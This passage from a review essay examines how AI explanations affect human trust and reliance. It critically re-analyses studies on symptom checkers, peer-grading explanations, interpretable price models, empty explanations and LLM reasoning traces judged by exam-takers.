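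The disease made a clearer difference. Trust scores for the two diseases differed significantly among people who saw the main symptoms (P = 0.001), similar cases (P = 0.049) or no explanation (P = 0.006). The difference narrowly missed significance among those who saw the counterfactual (P = 0.053). But neither disease scored higher in every group. People who saw the main symptoms trusted the temporal arteritis diagnosis somewhat more, perhaps because scalp and jaw pain are distinctive. Those who saw the counterfactual or no explanation found the migraine diagnosis easier to understand.

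The researchers suggest that this is due to causal discounting, in which people give a cause less weight when other causes could have produced the same effect. Someone who hears about head and jaw pain may think of a stroke. The counterfactual explanation shows why the chatbot did not choose migraine but gives this person no reason to stop worrying about a stroke. Of the 195 people who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease. Woodcock and her co-authors therefore recommend that symptom checkers find out which diseases a user has in mind and explain why those diseases don't fit.

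The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. No explanation ruled out a list of likely worries, and the researchers did not ask participants which diseases they had thought of. The fearful comments were equally common for both diseases, although the researchers expected the problem to be worse for the unfamiliar one. Some of the differences in trust may reflect alarm rather than familiarity, because about 90% of people considered temporal arteritis at least moderately serious, compared with 30% for migraine. Participants were also watching someone else's consultation, and people with real symptoms might examine an explanation more closely.

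### When no explanation succeeds

Even if a chatbot asks users about their worries, it may fail to find an explanation that makes sense to them. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that this can happen even when the explainer is honest, both sides want the explanation to succeed and they share relevant knowledge. Anyone who wants to use the output must then trust it without understanding the reasons for it.

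They support this with a mathematical model in which knowledge is a network of concepts. The explainer knows N concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener already knows K of the others. The explainer mentions one concept at a time. As soon as the listener recognises one, the explainer can connect it to the new concept, and the explanation succeeds. For example, an engineer explaining a random forest to a doctor may fail with the mathematics but succeed by comparing the trees to second opinions.

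The explainer doesn't know which concepts the listener shares. If the listener knows K of N concepts, finding a shared one takes N/(K + 1) attempts on average. With 300 concepts, that is about 27 attempts if the listener knows 10 of them, and 6 attempts if the listener knows 49.

Every attempt takes time, so it makes sense to continue only while the expected benefit of the next attempt exceeds its cost. At attempt t, the expected benefit is

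E(Bₜ) = B · μₜ / (N − t)

where B is the value of a successful explanation, μₜ is the current estimate of how many concepts the two sides share, and N − t is the number of concepts not yet tried. Each failure lowers μₜ, because it suggests that they have less in common than they thought.

If every possible amount of shared knowledge seems equally likely at the start, the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. If each attempt takes effort worth a tenth of B, the two sides should give up after eight failures. With 300 concepts, there is still a 97% chance at that point that they share at least one. This confirms the central result that people can sensibly abandon an explanation that would eventually have worked.

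The model proves that explanation can fail, but the same example shows that failure need not be common. Eight failures in a row happen only one time in nine, so the explanation succeeds in the other 89% of cases.

The model's conditions are also less ideal than Truong and colleagues suggest. The explainer picks concepts without knowing which ones the listener shares, and the two sides can find out only through failed attempts. A good teacher starts with concepts that most people know, and a language model can ask whether the user is a nurse or an accountant. If the explainer knew which concepts the listener shared, the first attempt would succeed. In other respects, Truong and colleagues' model makes explanation too easy. Every concept connects directly to every other, and the listener accepts any chain of connections, however long, whereas real listeners get lost or disagree.

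Truong and his co-authors also conclude that more knowledgeable systems are harder to understand. This follows if N grows while K stays the same. With 10 shared concepts, raising N from 300 to 3,000 raises the average number of attempts from about 27 to 273. But a system that knows more probably also shares more concepts with its users. If K also grew tenfold, to 100, the average would be about 30.

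When explanation fails, a user can still reject the output, check it or ask someone else, as a patient does when getting a second opinion. Users have to trust an output only if they want to use it but can neither understand nor check it. This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests, but it covers many ordinary uses of AI. For example, most patients can't check a diagnosis themselves.

Philosophers have long debated whether it is rational to trust experts without understanding their evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be. He can't follow the mathematics of relativity, but he believes the theory because he has good reason to think that physicists have good reasons for believing it. He argues that if people had to understand the evidence for everything they believed, they would have fewer and cruder beliefs.

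In later work Hardwig called this kind of trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that a layperson can have evidence about a source without being able to judge what it says. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a juror can find out whether a witness was at the scene of a crime and has good eyesight.

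Similar evidence exists for computer systems. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, list four reasons to trust a computer simulation whose workings nobody can fully follow: testing, checks that its results hold up when conditions vary, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends this approach from simulations to algorithms, arguing that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm gives true outputs most of the time. Truong and his co-authors themselves recommend that AI systems build verifiable track records in particular fields, much as calculators earned trust by being right.

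The argument shows that some trust must rest on something other than explanation, but this trust need not be blind. Explanations don't remove the need for trust. The model assumes an honest explainer, but users of AI systems usually can't tell whether an explanation is sound. A patient who finds a chatbot's reasons convincing still has to trust that they are its real reasons.

A system's track record can also mislead, because it comes from past conditions. The newsgroup classifier had a high test score, but its explanations indicated that it would do badly on new web pages.

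## Explanations with too much detail

More detail can prevent misleading omissions, and participants in the music experiment trusted the fullest explanations most. But a full explanation takes longer to read, and readers may lose track of what matters or learn something they dislike. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) concluded from an experiment with online students that trust requires "not too little and not too much" transparency, although its results support a narrower claim.

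### Peer grades explained at three levels

The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants had graded homework more harshly than others. Students complained, and the instructor calmed them by promising to correct the grades statistically. When the instructor then announced both the original and the corrected grades, the students were upset again.

Kizilcec tested something similar in a large online course where students graded one another's essays. An algorithm combined the peer grades, adjusting for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Each of the 103 students also graded their own essay, which gave Kizilcec a measure of the grade they expected. They then received their final grade with one of three levels of detail, assigned at random:

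- **Low (39 students):** one sentence that gave the grade and called it "the grade you received from your peers".
- **Medium (34 students):** a short paragraph explaining that a statistical procedure had adjusted the peer grades for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- **High (30 students):** the same paragraph, plus each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

On the same page, students rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair and how accurate the grading process was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The trust score was the average of these four ratings, from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the student's own.

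| Level of detail | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

At the low and high levels of detail, disappointed students trusted the grading significantly less than the others did, but at the medium level there was no gap. Across all students, the level of detail had no significant effect on trust (P = 0.42).

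At the medium level, disappointed students reported 0.70 points more trust than at the low level and the other students reported 0.48 points less, which closed the gap between them. Kizilcec concludes that explanations made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. The groups were small, so the 0.48-point drop could well be due to chance.

### What the high level added

The three messages differed in content as well as length, so "too much information erodes trust" is not a fair summary of the result. The medium message described a procedure and presented it as a correction for unfair graders. The high-level message added individual results, so a student could see that one peer had given a low grade, or that the algorithm had reduced a generous one. This might have lowered trust even in a very short message. Testing the effect of length alone would have required another group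 to read a longer description of the procedure without the raw grades.

The low-level message, a single sentence, was also less sound than the medium-level paragraph. It told students that their grade was the one their peers had given, although the algorithm had adjusted it. The two levels therefore differed in accuracy as well as in detail.

Kizilcec suggests two reasons for the lower trust at the high level. Students may have been confused, since they rated their understanding lower than at the medium level. The second reason comes from procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the process was fair. The medium message may have drawn students' attention to the process, and the raw grades may have drawn it back to the outcome.

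The ratings of understanding seem to point to confusion as the cause, but Kizilcec notes that disappointed students may have protected their self-image by blaming the grade on a process they couldn't follow. The difference matters to designers because a clearer layout might reduce confusion but would do little for a student who understands the raw grades and resents them.

The result is harder to interpret because the trust score includes the question about understanding. Some of the drop in "trust" is therefore a drop in reported understanding, and Kizilcec doesn't say how much. Only one of the four questions used the word "trust", and it was about the other students, not the algorithm.

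The groups were also very small. Judging from the published statistics, about 20 disappointed students saw the low-level message and about 15 saw the high-level one. Kizilcec compared disappointed students with other students at each level, but he did not report directly testing whether disappointed students trusted the grading less at the high level than at the medium level. If about half of the medium group was also disappointed, a difference as large as the one between medium and high would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and one as large as the rise from low to medium about 8% of the time. The difference between low and high could easily be due to chance, so the evidence suggests that the extra detail undid the benefit of the explanation, but not that it lowered trust below what the single-sentence message produced.

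Kizilcec also did not check whether the disappointed students' essays deserved better grades, so some of those who lost trust in the process may have been right to.

### Later tests of parts of the result

The closest follow-ups tested only parts of Kizilcec's design. *What Are You Hiding?* (2018) reports an experiment with the E-meter, a program that rated the emotion in people's writing. Some users saw only the overall rating, and others also saw how the program had rated individual words. Among users who saw only the overall rating, the more it differed from their own view, the less accurate they thought the program was (a correlation of −0.90). Among users who also saw the word ratings, the correlation was only −0.18 and could have been due to chance.

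This resembles the change from Kizilcec's low level to his medium level, because an explanation reduced the effect of an unexpected result. However, the experiment had no third level, so it didn't test whether even more detail would have undone the benefit. The groups had only 23 and 18 people. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) reports the same two correlations and appears to describe the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation.

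In *Examining the Impact of Algorithm Awareness on Wikidata's Recommender System Recoin*, Benjamin, Müller-Birn and Razniewski (2020) reused Kizilcec's four questions. They asked 105 people to improve the Wikidata entry on the astronaut Chris Hadfield, mostly with help from a tool that suggests missing facts, and then graded each person's work from A to F. One group saw a written explanation modelled on Kizilcec's medium level, and another could explore the calculation interactively. The two groups' ratings of their understanding did not differ significantly.

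The answers to the four questions also agreed less closely than in Kizilcec's study. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions agree, was 0.83 in that study but between 0.51 and 0.79 in the five Wikidata groups. Understanding correlated with trust at only 0.33, and even more weakly with fairness and accuracy. This is a good reason not to average understanding and trust into one score.

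In Kizilcec's study, students who got the grade they expected reported slightly more trust when the explanation had a high level of detail (3.89) than when it had a medium level (3.70). These figures don't support Benjamin and colleagues' claim that Kizilcec found that high detail harms trust whether or not the grade was disappointing.

The experiment with the pancake robot and the rescue drone comes closer to testing quantity, because its full explanations contained more reasons of the same kind, all of them true. Winikoff found that full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. He suggests that they were too long or too complex, but calls this speculation. The shorter explanations that did better also answered a more specific question, so irrelevant reasons may have lowered trust regardless of length.

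### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

Detail can also affect how well people use a system without changing how much they say they trust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, nearly all with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount to the price for each bathroom, each square foot and so on.

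The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the amounts it added for each feature, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. The visible amounts were a completely sound explanation because the model used them to make its predictions.

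In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. For each of these, people who were given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had odd layouts. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same space with one bathroom.

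People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. They reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

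Seeing how the model worked made people worse at correcting its mistakes. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who did not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, estimates were most accurate among people who had no model and least accurate among those who saw the model's workings.

The effect didn't appear in every experiment. The table shows whether people who saw the model's workings were worse at correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment.

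| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Worse with visible workings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the US | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's predictions | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, with a message pointing out the odd layout | No clear difference |

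The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the model's. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible workings and the eight-feature model with hidden ones. It also did not change when the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a "human expert".

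Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the cause was information overload, with the numbers on the screen distracting people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment fits this, because the difference disappeared when people got a message to look at the layout. But overload would be surprising, since this experiment used only the two-feature model, whose explanation could hardly be much shorter. People may instead have checked that the sum looked right without asking whether anyone would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms. If so, a shorter explanation wouldn't have helped.

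The harm from longer explanations was clearer with ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw all the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions. Their own estimates of the prices were also further from the model's predictions and less accurate. According to the 2018 version of the paper, people would have done better on average by following the model. This is some evidence that showing complicated workings reduces reliance on a fairly good model, although the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the data.

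### What slows people down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared how much different kinds of complexity make explanations harder to use. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each explanation was a list of rules, for example that an alien who is calm in sunny weather wants vegetables. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a machine learning system might produce.

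People used the rules to work out what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether that would change if one fact about the alien were different. The researchers varied the number of rules, the length of each rule's outcome, how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. For example, a list might define the new concept "relaxed" as "calm or nodding" and then use it in its other rules.

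The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each outcome | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Concepts named and defined separately, not written out inside the rules | 7.9 seconds | 13 seconds |
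| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

A new concept therefore slowed people about as much as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition on time could have been due to chance, and after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, length had a clear effect in only one of the two settings. More surprisingly, people were faster when a concept was written out in full inside a long rule than when it had a name and its own definition. Programmers and lawyers define terms to keep documents short, but someone who reads an explanation only once may spend more time looking up the definition than the shorter text saves.

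None of these changes had a significant effect on the share of correct answers. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they believe that people coped with harder explanations by taking longer. A doctor with two minutes per patient couldn't do this, so the same complexity might cause mistakes in a clinic. The researchers also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 they recruited and probably removed those most likely to get lost in a complicated explanation.

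People rated explanations with more lines and more new concepts as harder to use, but the researchers did not ask about trust. Explanations that slow people down don't necessarily make them distrust a system. Kizilcec's medium message mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which must have meant nothing to many of the students. Yet among disappointed students, those who read it reported the most trust. The rule lists were also short, with at most about ten lines, while the reasoning traces of language models can run to many pages.

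### Quantity or delivery

If readers struggle because an explanation gives them everything at once, a designer can use progressive disclosure, which shows a short explanation first and lets readers ask for more. As *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) puts it, this keeps the complexity but lets readers decide when they see it and how closely they look.

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) argued for using the approach in its title to explain AI systems. Participants expected a system that gave continuous, detailed feedback to perform better than a less transparent one, but changed their minds after using it. Users' comments suggested that the constant feedback distracted them and upset the simple theories they had formed about how the system worked. Springer and Whittaker concluded that users might benefit from simplified feedback at first, partly because it hides possible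 errors. This could help people learn to use a good system, but hiding a bad system's errors will lead people to trust it more than they should.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested the amount of detail separately from how it was presented. Their explanations described the data developers had used to train an AI system, including how they had collected it, what it contained and what it was for. The 32 participants read either summaries or detailed versions, shown either all at once or step by step on request. They then assessed the system's strengths and weaknesses.

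The detailed explanations required significantly more mental effort than the summaries, but they also increased trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding, and participants preferred them. Showing explanations step by step made people feel that they had learned more but did not reliably reduce the effort. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a workshop paper on the same study, adds that the step-by-step display did not meaningfully affect trust either.

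(Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a different account, in which step-by-step display kept effort low and users preferred the summaries. The published abstract contradicts both points and is the better source.)

In this study, neither the amount of detail nor the way it was delivered harmed trust. Delivery may still matter, though. Even the detailed explanations scored only 3.5 out of 7 for mental effort, so progressive disclosure had little overload to relieve, and with 32 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

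The participants also had nothing at stake, because they were assessing an AI system in a scenario. Kizilcec's students had just received a grade that counted towards a certificate, and extra detail was associated with lower trust only among those disappointed by their grade. The two results are compatible if what the detail revealed to these students lowered their trust, rather than the length of the explanation.

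Lage and her co-authors cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others in which very detailed explanations from a medical decision aid also increased trust, but led to overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the overreliance but lowered trust. Anik and Bunt worry that their participants, who read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, may have felt that they understood the system better than they did. The summaries sometimes made people doubtful, which could be the better reaction if the data were poor.

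Short explanations can also take more effort than they seem to. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment on notices telling newspaper readers that AI had helped to produce an article. One-line notices took more of readers' visual attention, but detailed notices did not, even though they contained more text. Interviews suggested that the short notices left people wondering what the AI had done. Readers said they would prefer a notice that gave more detail on request. The notices explained AI's role in an article, not the reasons for an output, but a vague explanation of an output could raise similar questions.

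Many readers may not take in the detail. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants failed attention checks in the explanations, apparently because people don't read closely when a task is easy and the AI agrees with them. This fits Kizilcec's view that students who got the grade they expected had little reason to study the explanation. Written explanations took much longer to read than highlighted words or a figure. They strongly persuaded people without relevant experience, but created as much unwarranted as warranted trust.

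### Why a formula is not enough

The European Union's highest court has also heard a case about how much detail an explanation should give. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, an administrative court in Vienna held that the customer was entitled to see, among other things, the personal data behind the score and the mathematical formula that produced it.

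EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions that affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, press release on Case C-203/22). Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard, because it is not concise and intelligible enough. The company must instead describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

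A customer who can't read the formula won't notice, for example, that the company has wrongly recorded an old debt as unpaid. The apartment experiments suggest that even a readable formula may not be enough. People who could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom were worse at noticing when this led to an absurd price.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Lage's experiments give some support for stating this directly, because people found it hardest to work out from a list of rules whether changing one fact would change the outcome. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer to do this than to predict the system's recommendation, and they made more mistakes.

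The ruling is about the information people are entitled to, and the court did not claim that formulas reduce trust or that good explanations increase it. The full formula can still be useful, since someone with the right training could use it to check whether the simpler explanation is sound. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must take the matter to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

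## Poor explanations that increase trust

A poor explanation that looks right can raise trust, even if it contains no information, supports a wrong answer or leaves out what produced the answer. Random highlights and boxes around grass, by contrast, could lower trust because they looked wrong.

### Reasons that contain no information

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested how closely people attend to the reasons they hear. A researcher approached 120 people at a library copier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anyone using a copier.

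When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason and 93% when given the empty one. The form of a reason seemed to matter more than its content, at least when agreeing took little effort.

The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations of the experiment, some of them unsceptical. But people don't ignore reasons altogether. In the first of four studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes, 82 people were tested at copying machines, and some kinds of reason led to less compliance than others.

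In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested explanations that gave no real reason for a nutrition app's recommendations. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app then recommended salad for lunch. The researchers, not an algorithm, had chosen the meals.

Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw explanations with some content, such as that the app used these details to calculate calorie needs and body mass index, and also saw how certain the app was of each recommendation.

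| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Thought the scope and content of the explanations were right | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Even with groups this small, a difference in trust this large between no explanation and an empty one would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the researchers asked several questions, and all the participants had an IT background. The difference in salad choices could more easily be due to chance.

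The empty explanations also had some content. In one of them, people read that the recommended meal would work best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the group without explanations never read the claim that the meal would work best. All four people who chose the salad after empty explanations said they wanted the best result for their mother. They may have believed that claim rather than been swayed by the word "since".

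Eiband and her co-authors recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, as well as with no explanation. Without the empty ones, researchers can't tell whether a rise in trust comes from what an explanation says or merely from its presence. Few of the experiments on language models have included a group that received empty explanations.

### Exam answers that people could not check

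Language models usually add supporting details to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these details are reasons to think the answer is correct. The details need not describe how the model arrived at the answer.

Kim and her co-authors asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them responses from "Theta", a fictional model. Everyone saw some right and some wrong answers, with and without explanations. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong. When they saw explanations, people were also more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

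*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer. Each saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every accurate judgment.

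The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** everything R1 wrote before its answer.
- **Summary:** a summary of that trace in under 250 words, written by another model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something similar.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was correct, which another model wrote afterwards.
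- **Two-sided explanation:** arguments that the answer might be correct and that it might be incorrect, also written afterwards by another model.

Their main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

Someone who judges five of the eight answers correct, when two of those five are wrong, has a false trust of 40%.

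| Group | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

The researchers also calculated precision, recall and F1, which Ribeiro and his co-authors used for their simulated users. Precision here is 100% minus false trust, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, which suits cases where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

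| Group | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 0.569 | 0.547 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 0.658 | 0.589 | 60.4% |
| Summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 0.596 | 0.570 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 0.643 | 0.592 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 0.631 | 0.606 | 60.4% |

Palod and his co-authors conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They also conclude that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

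### Did the explanations make people accept more wrong answers?

People accepted 54% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 54% with reasoning traces, 51% with summaries, 58% with one-sided explanations and 47% with two-sided explanations. These rates are calculated from the first table, given that half of the answers were wrong. For example, with the answer only, people accepted 57.3% of all answers, and 47.3% of those were wrong. The wrong answers they accepted were therefore 27.1% of all answers, or 54% of the wrong ones.

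Reasoning traces therefore did not make people accept more wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 76.0% (a later table in the paper gives 60.4% and 75.0%). If all the judgments were independent, a rise that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Each person judged several answers, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but it still suggests that the traces were informative as well as persuasive.

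The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better. They raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%, but with about 100 judgments per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. They raised acceptance of right answers much more, from about 60% to 74%, so even one-sided explanations seem to have carried some information.

False trust was also highest in the group that saw no explanation, which contradicts the paper's statement that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. The researchers attributed this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation, but that was the situation the study was meant to examine.

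False trust measures how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong, which is useful to users, but it also depends on how many right answers people accept. With traces, people accepted as many wrong answers as before, and false trust fell from 47% to 42% only because they accepted more right ones. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore a better measure for researchers who want to know whether explanations mislead people.

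People who saw two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers least often, and the paper's statistical appendix partly supports this finding. People who saw one-sided explanations had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer compared with the two-sided group (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). No other group, including the one that saw no explanation, differed significantly from the two-sided group on wrong answers.

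In one analysis, two-sided explanations led to significantly higher overall accuracy than the answer alone. A simpler comparison puts the advantage at 7.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Traces matched two-sided explanations, at 60.4%, and may score slightly higher on F0.5. The paper reports an F0.5 of 0.589 for traces, but the precision and recall in the same table give 0.608, compared with 0.606 for two-sided explanations.

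Participants also said before each answer whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, they correctly judged 47% of the answers with no explanation, 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with either a summary or a two-sided explanation, and 59% with a trace. The experiment was designed for these cases, and traces did at least as well in them as anything else.

The traces may have helped because they contained signs of difficulty. In the paper's example, R1's trace for an integral includes a doubt about whether a rule always holds, followed by a check. If such doubts appeared more often before wrong answers, readers could have noticed the pattern. A short summary would remove most of these doubts, and a one-sided explanation would remove all of them. Nobody has tested this idea on these traces.

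Two-sided explanations may work because they give readers a reason for doubt that they could not have found themselves. However, the second model wrote a case against every answer, including the right ones. R1 solved the integral correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could make. Readers had to notice that it identified no actual error. If they sometimes missed this, that would explain why they accepted fewer right answers (68%) than people who saw traces or one-sided explanations (about 75%), though these differences could be due to chance.

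The results come from an adviser that was wrong unusually often. If 95% of its answers had been right, listing objections to each one would have had far more chances to make people reject a correct answer than to help them reject a wrong one.

### The most helpful explanation

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces.

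People trusted the one-sided explanation most, even though it had the weakest connection to how R1 reached its answer. R1 wrote the trace while working out its answer, so the trace might at least show how it got there. The one-sided explanation came from a different model, which was given the answer and told to explain why it was correct. That model had no information about how R1 reached the answer.

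When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers as correct, but their judgments were right only 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and were right 67% of the time. Palod and colleagues infer that the more convincing an explanation is, the worse people become at spotting wrong answers. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had just accepted the answer.

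### Length, confidence and clarity

People also judge explanations by features that have little to do with whether the answer is right, such as length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how confident people are in a model's answers and how confident the model is. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. The model's usual explanations therefore left out useful information it had about its reliability.

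A confident tone has a less direct effect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, an experiment on moral judgments, Park and colleagues varied both the flaws in the reasoning and its wording, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and "definitely" and "obvious" to others.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
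| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, especially when it had a step missing. Tone had no significant effect on trust, but the expected effect was too small for a study with 800 people to detect. People who missed an error trusted the system about 1.1 points more than people who reported one, and a confident tone reduced error reports by only 6.5 percentage points compared with a neutral one, so the expected rise in average trust is about 0.07 points.

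People's trust in the system was much more closely related to their agreement with its verdict than to the quality of its reasoning. The correlation between trust and agreement was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. People who liked the verdict may have had little motive to examine the argument for it, or people who trusted the system may have deferred to its verdict. The researchers asked about trust and agreement at the same time, so the correlation can't show which came first.

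Clarity can also lead people to trust a worse answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents it has looked up. They showed crowd workers two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant documents and covered the question well. The worse one either covered a single aspect of the question or came from the model's memory instead of documents.

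Workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. In the rest, they preferred the worse answer or saw no difference. Their comments show that they often chose the worse answer because it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. One worker praised an answer for its "practical, named resources", and others liked specific examples, whether or not the examples were true.

The researchers then added truthful explanations. The better answer came with its sources or a note that it covered several aspects, and the worse one came with a warning, such as "no traceable origin". Workers now preferred the better answer in 165 of the 300 comparisons.

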